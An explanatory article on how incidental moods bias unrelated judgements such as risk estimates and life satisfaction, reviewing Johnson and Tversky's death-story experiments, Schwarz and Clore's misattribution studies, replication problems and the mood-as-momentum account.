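# How feelings bias judgements of things that did not cause them

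## When a feeling counts as a bias

People's feelings can shift their judgements of things that did not cause those feelings. Suppose a woman hears that an old friend is seriously ill. An hour later, a survey interviewer rings and asks how likely the river is to flood her town in the next ten years. The illness has no bearing on the river, but she feels low and gives a higher figure than she would have the day before. Psychologists have studied such shifts since the 1970s, mostly in laboratory experiments, and have reported them in judgements of risks, other people, products and life as a whole. It is less clear whether the shifts are as large as the early reports suggested, and when they occur at all.

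### Moods, emotions and their sources

Affect is any pleasant or unpleasant feeling, including moods and emotions. A mood is mild, lasts for a while and is not about anything in particular. An emotion is shorter, stronger and about something definite, such as a growling dog. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, illustrates the difference with ordinary speech, in which people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. An emotion can fade into a mood. The woman's first shock was an emotion about her friend, but an hour later, with her mind on the interviewer's questions, what remains is closer to a mood.

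Psychologists describe affect along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Gloom and panic are both unpleasant, but arousal is low in gloom and high in panic.

Whether a feeling counts as a bias depends mostly on where it comes from. Integral affect comes from the thing the person is judging, and incidental affect comes from something else. If the woman feels a jolt of dread when she pictures brown water coming up the street, that dread is integral to her judgement about floods, while her sadness about her friend is incidental to it. The same sadness would be integral if someone asked her how much the friend means to her. A judgement is mood-congruent if it has moved in the direction of the judge's mood, so that things look worse in a bad mood and better in a good one.

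Integral affect can be evidence because it is a response to the thing being judged. In Schwarz's example, Tom feels good when he sees Susan. If she is the cause, it makes sense for him to consider the feeling in at least some of his judgements of her, but if the cause is the sunshine, the feeling is not evidence about her. A rough test is whether the feeling would have been the same had the object been different. Tom would have felt just as good in the sunshine with someone else, and the woman would be just as sad if she lived on a hill.

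Integral affect can still mislead. Tom's warmth towards Susan is good evidence that he will enjoy her company but poor evidence that she can do his accounts. Dread of floods is evidence of their likelihood only to the extent that experience has linked the dread to real danger. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which people reacted strongly to a small chance of a highly emotional event but barely reacted to increases in that chance. Still, integral affect is a response to the thing being judged. Incidental affect normally has no such connection, though a mood and a risk can share a cause. If the woman's bad news had been that the river had just wrecked her friend's house upstream, she would have been right to raise her estimate, but because of the news, not her sadness.

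Schwarz and Clore (2007), in *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*, explain why people confuse feelings that have different sources: "we have only one window on our experience". Sadness about a friend and unease about a river are felt together, and neither feeling shows what caused it. People tend to assume that their feelings are about whatever they are attending to.

### How experimenters look for the bias

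Nobody can see the bias in a single answer. The woman's figure might be high because she is sad, or because she has studied the council's flood maps. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to groups and give each group a task that induces a different feeling. *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction* (Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi, 2024), for instance, tests a procedure that combines mood-inducing sentences, sounds and the recall of personal memories. Other researchers use films or newspaper stories. The participants then move on to what looks like a separate study and judge something unrelated to the first task. If the sad group gives more negative answers on average, something in the induction caused the difference. The experimenter doesn't need to know the true chance of a flood, because two groups with the same knowledge of floods should not differ.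 A third group in a neutral mood helps to show whether sad people judged more harshly or happy people more kindly.

Schwarz points out that integral feelings occur together with the features that cause them, so someone who rates a kind colleague highly may be relying on the warm feeling or on the kindness itself. Researchers therefore use incidental feelings, such as those caused by an unrelated film, to isolate the influence of the feeling. Schwarz criticises the psychologist Joseph Forgas for concluding from such experiments that feelings can inform a judgement only by mistake. Because the experiments deliberately use misleading feelings, they don't show how often people's feelings serve them well.

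Most experimenters add a manipulation check, a question about how participants feel, to confirm that the mood induction worked, but answering it can remove the effect they want to measure. Schwarz and Clore describe work by Keltner, Locke and Audrain in which people who labelled their feelings with specific emotion words no longer showed the mood effect, presumably because searching for the right word made them think about the cause of their feelings.

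Researchers usually measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If sad people put the chance of a flood at 34% on average and others at 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. Smaller effects require larger experiments to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs about 64 people in each group if d is 0.5, and close to 400 if d is 0.2.

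Replication means testing the same question with new data to see whether the finding holds. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For two groups of equal size, that is roughly a fall in Cohen's d from 0.5 to 0.2.

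Part of the explanation is publication bias. Journals prefer statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce if there were no effect, so studies that happen to overestimate an effect get published while those with disappointing results do not. Soto and Schimmack (2024), in *Credibility of results in emotion science*, looked for this bias in 65,970 test statistics from two journals of emotion research. They used z-curve, a method that estimates how many weaker results went unpublished from the strength of the significant ones. They found clear signs of selection, though less in recent years, and predicted that between 15% and 70% of replications would succeed. Even that range may be too optimistic. Pek and colleagues objected in 2026 that z-curve can overestimate a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, when larger effects are also more likely to be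 published, and *A Response to Pek et al.’s Commentary on Z-Curve* concedes the point. Given these problems, a single small experiment on mood is weak evidence, even if it is famous.

### Two theories

The feelings-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore put forward in 1983, holds that people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it and treating the answer as evidence. The woman asked about floods has no figures to hand, notices that she feels bad, and takes the feeling as a sign that the prospect is bad. She need not reason this out, because on Schwarz's account people rely on their feelings by default, and doubting them takes some thought. A puzzle in his earlier work led Clore to the theory. He had argued that people come to like whoever is around when something pleasant happens, and Schwarz recalls him asking in the late 1970s why, in that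 case, the whole workforce does not fall for the paymaster. The theory explains this by source attribution, which means that people decide, rightly or wrongly, what caused a feeling, and discount the feeling if they attribute it to something other than what they are judging. Everyone knows that the pleasure of payday comes from the money. Conversely, someone who feels gloomy despite every reason to be cheerful may treat the gloom as especially strong evidence.

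On the rival account, mood-congruent recall, feelings bias judgement by affecting which memories come to mind. Alice Isen and colleagues proposed a version in 1978, and Gordon Bower gave it its best-known form in *Mood and memory* (1981). On this view, memory is a network in which each emotion is a unit linked to ideas and events of the same valence. Sadness activates its unit, the activation spreads along the links, and memories that receive enough of it enter consciousness. The woman remembers the winter when the cellar flooded but not the thirty dry ones. She may reason soundly from the memories she recalls, but they are a skewed sample.

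The memory half of this account has a fair amount of support. In *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, Faul and LaBar (2023) reviewed studies that induced moods in healthy people. The studies often reported better memory for material that matched the mood, though in some cases people recalled the opposite and so repaired their mood. The same network also predicts that people best remember what they learned in the mood they are in now, whatever the material, but this prediction has less support. In *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, participants learned one list of words while happy and another while sad, and later recalled about as many words from the list that did not match their mood as from the one that did. Schwarz and Clore raise a more general doubt, because many inductions have people read or think about sad things, and these ideas may prompt the recall rather than the sad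 mood itself.

Both theories predict mood-congruent judgements, so a difference between sad and happy groups doesn't show which theory is right. Their predictions differ when the person judging learns where the feeling came from. Suppose the interviewer says, before asking about floods, "You sound upset; I hope it isn't bad news." If the woman had been treating her sadness as evidence about the river, she now has a reason to stop, and her estimate should return to normal. If her estimate was high because her mood brought the flooded cellar to mind, the cellar is still in her mind, and her estimate should stay high. So only the feelings-as-information theory predicts that the effect will vanish when people attribute the feeling to another source, even wrongly. Schwarz and Clore tested this in several ways, including by telephoning people on sunny and rainy days.

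The test is good but not conclusive. A person who knows she is gloomy might also distrust her gloomy memories and adjust her answer to allow for them. The theories are also compatible, since someone can misread a mood and remember selectively at the same time.

### A worked illustration

A small formula helps to separate the pieces. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

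judgement = (1 − w)E + w(T + M)

Here E is what the evidence supports, T is the feeling from the target (the thing being judged), M is the feeling from elsewhere, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the judge gives to feelings. M appears only in the last term, so the bias is wM.

The woman rates her town's safety from floods on a scale from −5 to +5. The maps support a rating of 2, the thought of the river makes her slightly uneasy (T = −1), and the news about her friend has left her with M = −2. With w = 0.3, she would have given 1.1 on an ordinary day and now gives 0.5, a bias of −0.6. If she relied less on her feelings, with w = 0.1, the bias would be −0.2. If she recognised that M came from the news about her friend and set it aside, the bias would be 0. She might also overcorrect, adjusting too much for a suspected bias. If she subtracts −3 when M is −2, she is left with +1 in place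 of M, the bias becomes +0.3, and she rates the town as safer than she would have if her friend had been well.

The second and third cases both help, but a judge who lowers w discounts T along with M, even though T may have been useful, whereas a judge who sets M aside keeps T.

According to Schwarz's review, people rely on their feelings more when they are choosing for themselves rather than for others, when they are judging whether something will be enjoyable rather than useful, and when time is short. They rely on them less when they know the subject well. Schwarz expects overcorrection mainly when people have nothing else to go on, because they then have to guess how far to adjust for the suspect feeling and usually adjust too much. People with plenty of other information can set the feeling aside and use that information instead.

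The formula follows the feelings-as-information account, because it treats the mood as a separate input that the judge can drop. On the recall account, the mood would change E, what the evidence seems to be. If gloomy memories lowered the woman's E from 2 to 1.5, her rating would fall by 0.35 (with w at 0.3), and setting M aside would not reverse that fall.

It also leaves out the wish to change one's mood. A sad person may look for cheerful thoughts, which can raise the judgement without any overcorrection. Arousal is missing too. Asutay and Västfjäll (2022), in *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, did fit a model to data from 101 people who made a series of risky choices, and found that people were more averse to risk and losses when they had reported higher arousal beforehand. M is also a fixed number here, whereas real feelings change over time. Asutay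 and Västfjäll (2024), in *Affective integration in experience, judgment, and decision-making*, criticise most earlier research for the same simplification.

### How the two kinds of affect combine

Adding T to M is itself a guess. Västfjäll and colleagues reviewed the research on integral and incidental affect, found that few studies had looked at both together, and described three ways the two might combine. In the first, people judge the object in line with their mood, which is the usual mood-congruent effect. In the second, the object seems better by contrast with a bad mood and worse by contrast with a good one. In one such experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. The third is simple addition, in which feelings of the same valence strengthen each other and opposite ones cancel. Västfjäll and colleagues expect addition mainly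 when people have little idea where the incidental feeling came from. Their example is an experiment in which people listened to a philosophical talk in a happy or sad voice, without realising that the voice had affected their mood, and then responded to something humorous.

The formula comes closest to this third pattern. It can explain the second only as overcorrection, which is too narrow, because that pattern may also arise when people use the earlier experience as a standard of comparison.

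There is also evidence that people often average feelings where one would expect them to add them. The two rules give different results when a mildly good feeling joins a very good one. If T = 4 for a delightful thing and M = 1 for a slightly good mood, the sum is 5 but the simple average is 2.5, so under averaging the mood would make the thing seem less delightful. In one study that Västfjäll and colleagues describe, consumers preferred an excellent bed on its own to the same bed with a moderately good chest included. Bed and chest are both part of the offer, so this shows averaging within integral affect and provides little evidence about moods. In a more relevant experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues themselves, people expected less of a warm glow from helping a child when unrelated unpleasant pictures appeared beside the child's photograph. Asutay, Genevsky and colleagues compared several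 fitted models of how people feel after seeing a series of images. The best was a weighted average in which stronger and more recent images counted for more, with a separate contribution from the feeling on the previous trial. However, these models predict the feelings people report, not their judgements of an object.

Västfjäll and colleagues call the relative weights of integral and incidental affect "unknown". They assume that integral affect counts for more because it is relevant by definition, and they argue that incidental affect gains influence as the integral feeling becomes weaker or less definite. In the formula, M would then need its own weight, which would shrink as T grows. They first tested this idea in a study of charitable giving. People in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the recipient was an unidentified victim, but not when the recipient had a name and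 a photograph.

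## News of one death, everyday mood and the judged frequency of unrelated events

Few people know how many of their compatriots die each year in fires or from stomach cancer, and most have no strong feeling about the number. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that incidental affect has more influence when integral affect is weak. If so, a passing mood should easily shift these estimates. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky looked for such a shift in four experiments, reported in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). Later researchers often cite the paper as evidence that a bad mood makes the world look more dangerous.

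### One death and seventeen causes

Earlier research on perceived risk had concentrated on memory. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people think homicide much more common than suicide, although the reverse is true, and argued that people judge a cause of death to be frequent if they can easily recall examples of it. Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, the first report of their work, pointed out that reading about a disaster often upsets people as well as giving them another example to remember, and that the upset might have effects of its own.

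Experiment 1 had 72 participants. Some read a newspaper-style account of one person's death by leukaemia, fire or homicide, and the others read no such story. The experimenters passed the reading off as part of a study of newspaper reporting. Everyone then estimated how many people die each year from each of 17 causes, in what looked like an unrelated questionnaire. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how often such deaths happen. Readers reported feeling much more depressed than the control group.

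Johnson and Tversky distinguished four possible outcomes. The story might have no effect, which is the rational response, since one death is hardly any evidence about a national total. It might have a local effect, raising estimates only for the cause of death in the story. It might have an effect graded by similarity, so that a leukaemia story also raises estimates for other cancers, but by less. Or it might have a global effect, raising all the estimates. The invented figures below show how each outcome would look after the leukaemia story. Each figure is the readers' typical estimate divided by the control group's, so 1.0 means no difference.

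| Cause judged | No effect | Local | Graded | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Stomach cancer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Tornadoes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

To tell whether the effect was graded, the experimenters needed to measure how similar people find different causes of death. They collected similarity ratings and fitted a tree to them. Each cause is the tip of a branch, and the more alike people find two causes, the shorter the path between them along the branches. Leukaemia is close to stomach cancer and far from tornadoes. A graded effect would be smaller for causes farther from the one in the story.

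The typical estimate in each group was a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Guesses about deaths vary so widely that an ordinary average can depend almost entirely on one person. Suppose four people in the control group guessed that fire kills 500, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people a year. The ordinary average is 3,375 and the geometric mean is 2,000. If the last person had guessed 800,000 instead, the ordinary average would be about 60 times as large, but the geometric mean would only roughly triple.

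The ratio is one group's geometric mean divided by another's. Suppose the control group's figure for fire is 2,000 and people who read the fire story give 3,500, a ratio of 1.75. Either a local or a global effect could produce that ratio. The rest of the row shows which it is, because it gives the estimates for fire from readers of the other stories. If their figures are close to 2,000, the effect is local. If readers of the leukaemia story give 3,400 and readers of the homicide story 3,300, with ratios of 1.7 and 1.65, then the fire story raises estimates for fire hardly more than the other stories do. Some stories may also be more upsetting than others, so to show a local effect, the ratio for the cause in the story has to be clearly higher than that story's average ratio as well as the other ratios in its row.

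The stories raised estimates for causes of death in general. Averaged over all the causes, people who had read about a death gave estimates 74% higher than the control group's. One story raised estimates by 133%, and the other two by 56% and 50%. Estimates were higher than the control group's in 41 of the 51 comparisons (17 causes for each of three stories). The similarity between the death in the story and the cause being judged made no detectable difference, which surprised Johnson and Tversky. People who had read about a fatal stabbing raised their estimates for homicide no more than their estimates for natural hazards.

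The rise in all the estimates is hard to explain by memory alone. Someone who has just read about a stabbing has a vivid example of homicide in mind and no new example of a tornado. Bower's network can account for some of the global rise, because sadness would activate unhappy memories of every sort, but the content of the story should still have raised the estimate for homicide more than the others. The feelings-as-information theory predicts a global rise, because the reader brings the same bad feeling to all 17 questions.

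### How strong the evidence is

The 51 comparisons are far from independent, so the 41 rises are weaker evidence than they would be if each comparison were a separate coin toss. In that case, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. The same people made all 17 estimates, and someone who gives a high figure for floods probably gives a high figure for strokes too. All 51 comparisons also share one control group. If that group happened to include a few people who give low estimates, nearly every ratio would be above 1 even if the stories had no effect.

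The relevant sample size is therefore closer to 72, the number of people, than to 51 times that number. If the four groups were equal in size, there were 54 readers and 18 people in the control group. If, for illustration, a person one standard deviation above the average gave figures 2.7 times as high as a typical person's, a gap of 74% would be about two standard errors wide, which only just meets the usual standard of significance. The gap would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.55, and an experiment of this size would detect a true effect that large only about half the time. The direction of the result is more believable than the figure of 74%.

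The missing similarity effect also calls for some caution. Only three of the 51 comparisons match a story with its own cause of death, so the experiment could have missed a modest local effect. Johnson and Tversky knew that a null result needs a sensitive test, and in Experiment 2 they looked again for a local or graded effect but found another global one. Even in the original work, the size of the effect depended a good deal on which data were averaged. In the short report, Tversky and Johnson put the rise at about 40% across their first two studies, well below the 74% in the later paper's first experiment.

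### Sad news without a death, and happy news

The results of the first two experiments could be explained without mood. All the stories and questions were about death, so perhaps reading about any death makes people think that death is common. Experiment 3 therefore added non-fatal misfortunes, such as divorce and bankruptcy, to the questionnaire. It also gave some participants a depressing story in which a series of things went wrong in the main character's life, with no mention of death or risk. Estimates rose for divorce and bankruptcy as well, and the depressing story produced almost the same pattern as the stories about deaths. Tversky and Johnson concluded that a bad mood is enough to change the estimates, whatever caused it.

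In Experiment 4 people read about a happy event instead. Their estimates of risks fell across the board, by about as much as estimates had risen in the earlier experiments. This is probably the most useful of the four results, because having misfortune on one's mind could explain the earlier rises but not why good news about one person would make strokes or floods seem rarer.

However, all the events on these questionnaires were undesirable. Sad people gave higher numbers and happy people lower ones, but mood may have changed only how they used numbers, not how bad the world seemed to them. Ruling that out required asking about good events too. Sad people's estimates for good events should rise if sadness just makes them write larger numbers, and fall if it makes them pessimistic.

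Wright and Bower (1992), in *Mood effects on subjective probability assessment*, examined how mood affects the probabilities people assign to uncertain events. *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices* reports that their happy participants were more optimistic and their sad participants more pessimistic. In its review of earlier work, *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* (2025) similarly reports that positive emotions increase estimates for desired outcomes and decrease them for undesired ones, while negative emotions do the opposite. A general tendency to give high estimates can't explain that pattern.

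The music experiment measured choices rather than estimates. Participants chose between gambles for real money after hearing happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing, and each person experienced every condition. Their choices differed between conditions in a way consistent with a change in how much weight they gave to probabilities. Because the gambles had set odds, participants had nothing to estimate and little reason to search their memory for examples, so the effect is easier to explain by how they felt about the odds than by what they remembered.

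Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Johnson and Tversky's experiments, with the same stories and questions and a much larger sample. Later work on mood and risk is at best a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by different means. It supports the general direction of the effect but not every detail. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* reports that sadness and anger shift estimates of different events, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that is the same for every misfortune. A conceptual replication also can't show whether the original 74% rise was accurate or inflated by chance. Given how much effects in other areas of psychology have shrunk when researchers retested them, a large new study would be more likely to find a smaller rise than a larger one.

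### Mood in a replication of the affect heuristic

The closest thing to a modern retest concerns a related idea, the affect heuristic, which is the proposal that people judge the risks and benefits of a thing by their overall feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will think it both dangerous and useless, although technologies with large risks usually have large benefits, because people would not otherwise accept them. Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits and checking whether their opinion of the other changed too.

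In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a passage that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and then rated both again. The main finding held up. People who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits, and people who read that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risks. The exception was that people who read that the benefits were low did not raise their ratings of the risks.

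These findings all concern integral affect, if they concern affect at all. Efendić and colleagues say they replicated a link between judgements of risk and benefit but did not show that feelings produce it. People may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

Efendić and colleagues also measured incidental mood by asking the American participants how pleasant and how activated they felt at that moment, on sliders from −100 to 100. The researchers considered several ways mood might matter. People might mistake their mood for a reaction to the technology, which would change the strength of the link between risk and benefit. A bad mood might instead make every technology look riskier and less useful without affecting the link. Or people in a pleasant mood might take less notice when they read about high risks.

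The link was slightly stronger in people who felt better. In the statistical model, each one-point change in the rating people had read about went with an opposite change of 0.70 in the other rating, and each unit of pleasure strengthened this by 0.09 (p = 0.025). Pleasure on its own did not significantly predict the change in the other rating (B = 0.03, p = 0.56). That does not refute Johnson and Tversky, because the model predicted how far people changed their ratings after reading the passage, and a gloomy person might have rated the risks as high from the start.

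The first result is fragile. It was one of several tests involving pleasure and arousal, so a p-value of 0.025 is unremarkable. It also conflicts with a 2014 experiment, which Efendić and colleagues cite, in which a negative mood strengthened the link. They suggest that happy people may rely more on mental shortcuts, but acknowledge that very few of their participants felt bad, so the study provides little evidence about bad moods. They also measured mood without trying to change it, which introduces difficulties that Johnson and Tversky avoided.

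### The moods people already have

Experimenters can induce a mood with a newspaper story or a piece of music, but most moods arise without an experimenter, and the effect would be of limited interest if it appeared only in laboratories. Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, therefore took people in whatever mood they were already in and compared their moods with their judgements about things other than their own lives. On this account, a person should think good weather more likely when happy than when in a bad mood.

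Mayer and colleagues found mood-congruent judgements in three studies. The first, with 202 people, covered a range of specific emotions. The second, with 1,065, covered a range of tasks, and the third tested a statewide sample of 524 outside the laboratory. Mayer's related research gives examples of such tasks besides forecasts. In Mayer and Hanson (1995), *Mood-Congruent Judgment Over Time*, happy people judge pleasant attributes to be more applicable and pleasant examples of a category to be more typical. In an earlier study, *Cognitive involvement in the mood response system*, 194 students gave advice to others, estimated the probability of events and rated their associations to words. Performance on all three tasks correlated with mood.

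These samples are a great improvement on 72 people, and a result that holds in a statewide sample is unlikely to be a quirk of undergraduates. But large samples make very small correlations statistically significant. With 202 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to pass the usual threshold, with 524 about 0.09, and with 1,065 only 0.06. A correlation of 0.06 means that differences in mood account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in judgements. So an effect found across emotions, tasks and people could still be tiny in any one of them.

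A worse problem is that these results are correlations. Nobody assigned the moods, so happy and unhappy people may already have differed in other ways when they were asked about the weather.

### Other reasons why gloomy people make gloomy forecasts

Temperament is an obvious possible cause of both mood and forecasts. Cheerful people are in a good mood on most days, including the day of the survey, and they also expect things to turn out well. They would make the same forecasts on a bad day. Suppose temperament correlates 0.5 with mood on a given day and 0.4 with forecasts, and mood has no influence on forecasts. Mood and forecasts will still correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is easily large enough to be statistically significant in a sample of 202.

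There is evidence for both links in this chain. In the study of 194 students, the tasks that correlated with present mood also correlated with lasting mood-related traits, such as emotional distress. *Explicit and Implicit Affect and Judgment in Schizotypy* (Martin, Hua and colleagues, 2019) compared 95 students who scored very high on social anhedonia, which means taking little pleasure in other people's company, with 246 controls. The students rated how likely five good things were to happen to them compared with the average student, such as achieving many of their goals in the next six months. Those high in social anhedonia reported much less positive feeling at the time (d = −0.76) and gave lower forecasts (d = −0.37). Current mood and forecasts also correlated within each group. Some of the correlation across the whole sample came from a stable trait, so that correlation alone does not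 show that low mood caused pessimism.

Some of those forecasts may also have been right. A student who dislikes company may be less likely to achieve goals that depend on other people. And since participants in this study made their forecasts before they reported their feelings, thinking about how badly the next six months would go could have worsened their mood, rather than the other way round.

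Answering style is another possible explanation, and it is hard to exclude. Some people tick the high end of every scale. They will report that they feel very good and that sunshine is very likely, and the two answers will correlate even if neither means much. Asking about bad events as well helps with this, because such people should also call rain very likely, whereas a happy person with a mood-congruent bias should call it unlikely. It doesn't help with people who like to sound upbeat, because they will rate their mood and sunshine high and rain low, just as a happy person with the bias would.

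Temperament and answering style are fairly stable, so they can't easily explain why the same person forecasts better weather on Thursday than on Monday. Mayer and Hanson followed normal students over time and found that changes in a student's mood went along with changes in that student's judgements. This is the best evidence from natural moods, but something else that changed over the same period could have affected mood and judgement separately.

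People tend to feel better when the sun shines, for example, and a sunny day is more likely than a rainy one to be followed by more sun. Someone who is happy on a sunny Thursday and expects a fine Friday may be reasoning soundly from the weather she sees. A researcher who recorded only moods and forecasts would find that happier people expected better weather, even if their moods had not biased their forecasts.

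In a large set of experiments, Alempaki and colleagues primed over 1,900 participants with a positive or negative experience to see whether this would change their willingness to take risks. They found no systematic effect, but in the same data, feeling better was correlated with taking more risk. One explanation is that feeling good does not affect risk-taking and a third factor, such as temperament, is linked to both. Another is that the priming was too weak to change people's feelings much, and that feelings do affect risk-taking when they change. The results are hard to reconcile with the music experiment unless something like the second explanation is right or one of the two findings is a fluke.

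### When a mood is evidence

So far, the happy person on a sunny day has been reasoning from the sunshine, not from her mood. But when a mood shares a cause with the thing being judged, she might be right to reason from the mood itself. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that this is what moods are for.

Their argument starts from what causes moods. In a gambling task, people's happiness from moment to moment depended less on how much they had won than on whether they were doing better than expected, and 18,420 people who played a version on their phones showed the same pattern. Researchers call the difference between what a person gets and what she expected a reward prediction error. "Surprise" will do here, with a plus sign for good surprises and a minus sign for bad ones. Leaving out terms for safe rewards and for the expected value of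 gambles, the usual model is

mood = baseline + b(s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …)

where s₁ is the latest surprise, s₂ the one before it and so on, b is how strongly surprises affect the person, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old surprises fade. If γ is 0.5 and there have been three good surprises of 4 each, the sum in brackets is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the next outcome is exactly as expected, the sum drops to 3.5. A person can therefore be rich and in a neutral mood, provided that nothing has lately gone better or worse than expected. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) fitted a fuller version to several sets of gambling data. It accounted for between 47% and 69% of the variation in mood ratings on average, and surprises again counted for more than expected values.

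A mood of this kind tracks whether things have been getting better. Eldar and colleagues illustrate its use with an animal that feeds on fruit trees and learns separately how much each one bears. If rain has made all the trees more fruitful, learning about them one by one is slow. In an example with invented numbers, the animal expects 10 fruits from each tree and finds 14 on each of the first three. At the fourth tree it still expects 10, finds 14 again, and moves its expectation a quarter of the way towards what it found, to 11. But if the good mood from the first three trees makes the fourth harvest seem 2 fruits better than it is, the animal reacts as if it had found 16 and moves its expectation to 11.5. This is closer to the true yield, so the biased perception helps the animal learn faster.

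The same holds for change over time. If fruit is becoming more plentiful because spring is coming, there will probably be even more next week, and a good mood helps an animal raise its expectations sooner. When winter is coming, a low mood helps it lower them sooner. Eldar and colleagues suggest that human rewards such as skill, money, status and success in finding a partner often go together too. Somebody whose week has gone unexpectedly well in several respects may have good reason to expect more from the next one, even if she can't say why.

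This is a serious objection to treating every mood-congruent forecast as an error, but it is less clear how often it applies. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) describes the momentum idea as one family of models among several. There is much better evidence that surprises drive mood than that people's moods improve their forecasts.

The argument also assumes that the mood was caused by things related to the one being judged, which is not true in most experiments in this area. If the first three trees stood by a stream and the fourth does not, the fourth may bear its usual 10 fruits. The animal's good mood then makes them seem like 12, and its expectation rises to 10.5 when it should not have changed. Eldar and Niv produced this kind of error in a laboratory in 2015. People learned by trial and error which slot machines paid well, then won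 or lost $7 in a single draw on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a second set of machines with similar odds. The draw did not affect the machines. But among participants who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won the draw later preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, and those who had lost preferred the first. Each of these groups had 28 people, so the result should be treated with the same caution as those of other small experiments.

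In Johnson and Tversky's experiments, likewise, the experimenter decided who would read about a leukaemia death, so the gloom those readers felt was not evidence about tornadoes, or even about leukaemia. Gloom from a real newspaper is only slightly better evidence, because editors choose striking stories, and a day with a sad front page need not be a day on which more people died. The momentum argument also concerns rewards that people experience themselves. A bad week at work might be some evidence about the next week at work, but not about how many strokes occur in the country each year.

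Even a mood with a relevant cause can mislead a person who already knows the cause. Someone who loses her job in a recession has learned something about the economy and should lower her forecast for it. If she lowers it once because of what she knows and again because she feels bad, she has counted the same evidence twice.

Moods can also last after they have stopped being informative. Eldar and colleagues think a mood is most useful if it fades once expectations have caught up with events. If it lasts too long or is too strong, it starts to reinforce itself. A person in a bad mood sees an ordinary day as a poor one, is disappointed by it, and feels worse, so the next ordinary day looks poorer still. By then her mood reflects her earlier moods more than anything that has happened to her, and it stops getting worse only when her expectations have fallen to match what she thinks she is getting.

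## Rainy days, an odd room and satisfaction with life

The feelings-as-information theory predicts that if Johnson and Tversky had suggested to their readers that the newspaper story might be why they felt low, the readers' estimates would have fallen back to normal. Johnson and Tversky didn't test this, but Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested the same idea on a different judgement. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), they asked students how satisfied they were with their lives, after giving some of them something else to blame for their mood. The paper describes two experiments, one in a strange room and one over the telephone, and became one of the most cited in social psychology. Much larger studies have since found no effect of weather close to the one the telephone experiment reported.

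### Sad memories in a strange room

Schwarz had noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, even though nothing important had changed. He suspected that he simply felt better on those days, and that happier memories had little to do with it. To test this, he and Clore needed to put people in a bad mood and persuade some of them that it had an irrelevant cause. In their 2003 account, *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore recall considering placebo pills, ions in the air and the lighting. They settled on a storeroom in Clore's basement laboratory, which had once been used for hearing experiments on monkeys. It was small, dark and soundproofed, with insulation stapled to the walls and a single classroom chair, and was odd enough that students would believe almost anything about its effects.

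The 61 undergraduates thought they were taking part in a study of memory for sound. The experimenter told some of them that earlier students had complained of feeling depressed and tense in the room, told others that students had felt elated there, and told the rest nothing. Everyone listened to short piano sequences that they would have to recognise later. To fill the 25-minute wait, the experimenter asked them to help develop a "Life-Event Inventory" by describing in great detail a happy or sad event in their own lives. They then answered general questions, supposedly for the inventory, about how satisfied they were with their lives, and only afterwards answered questions about their mood.

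Schwarz gives the average answers, on a scale where 11 means very satisfied. The control group did not go through a mood induction.

| Event recalled | Told the room makes people tense | Told nothing | Told the room makes people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| None (control) | – | 8.9 | – |

Among students who heard nothing about the room, those who had written about a sad event were much less satisfied than the control group. But sad students who thought the room made people tense were almost as satisfied as the control group. They could blame the room for their sadness and seem to have stopped treating it as a sign that their lives were going badly. This is the discounting the theory predicts. In the opposite effect, which psychologists call augmentation, a sad mood counts for more because the room is supposed to cheer people up.

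Both patterns follow if people subtract the effect they think the room has on their mood and attribute the rest to their lives. For example, a student's mood might be −2, in invented units. If she believes the room lowers everyone's mood by 2, she attributes −2 − (−2) = 0 to her life. If she believes the room raises everyone's mood by 1, she attributes −2 − 1 = −3 to her life, which is worse than she feels.

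The evidence is better for discounting than for augmentation. The 61 students were spread over seven groups, so each average comes from only about nine people. The difference between 5.7 and 8.6 was still statistically significant, but the difference between 5.7 and 4.4 was not, although Schwarz cites the sad groups as an illustration of both discounting and augmentation.

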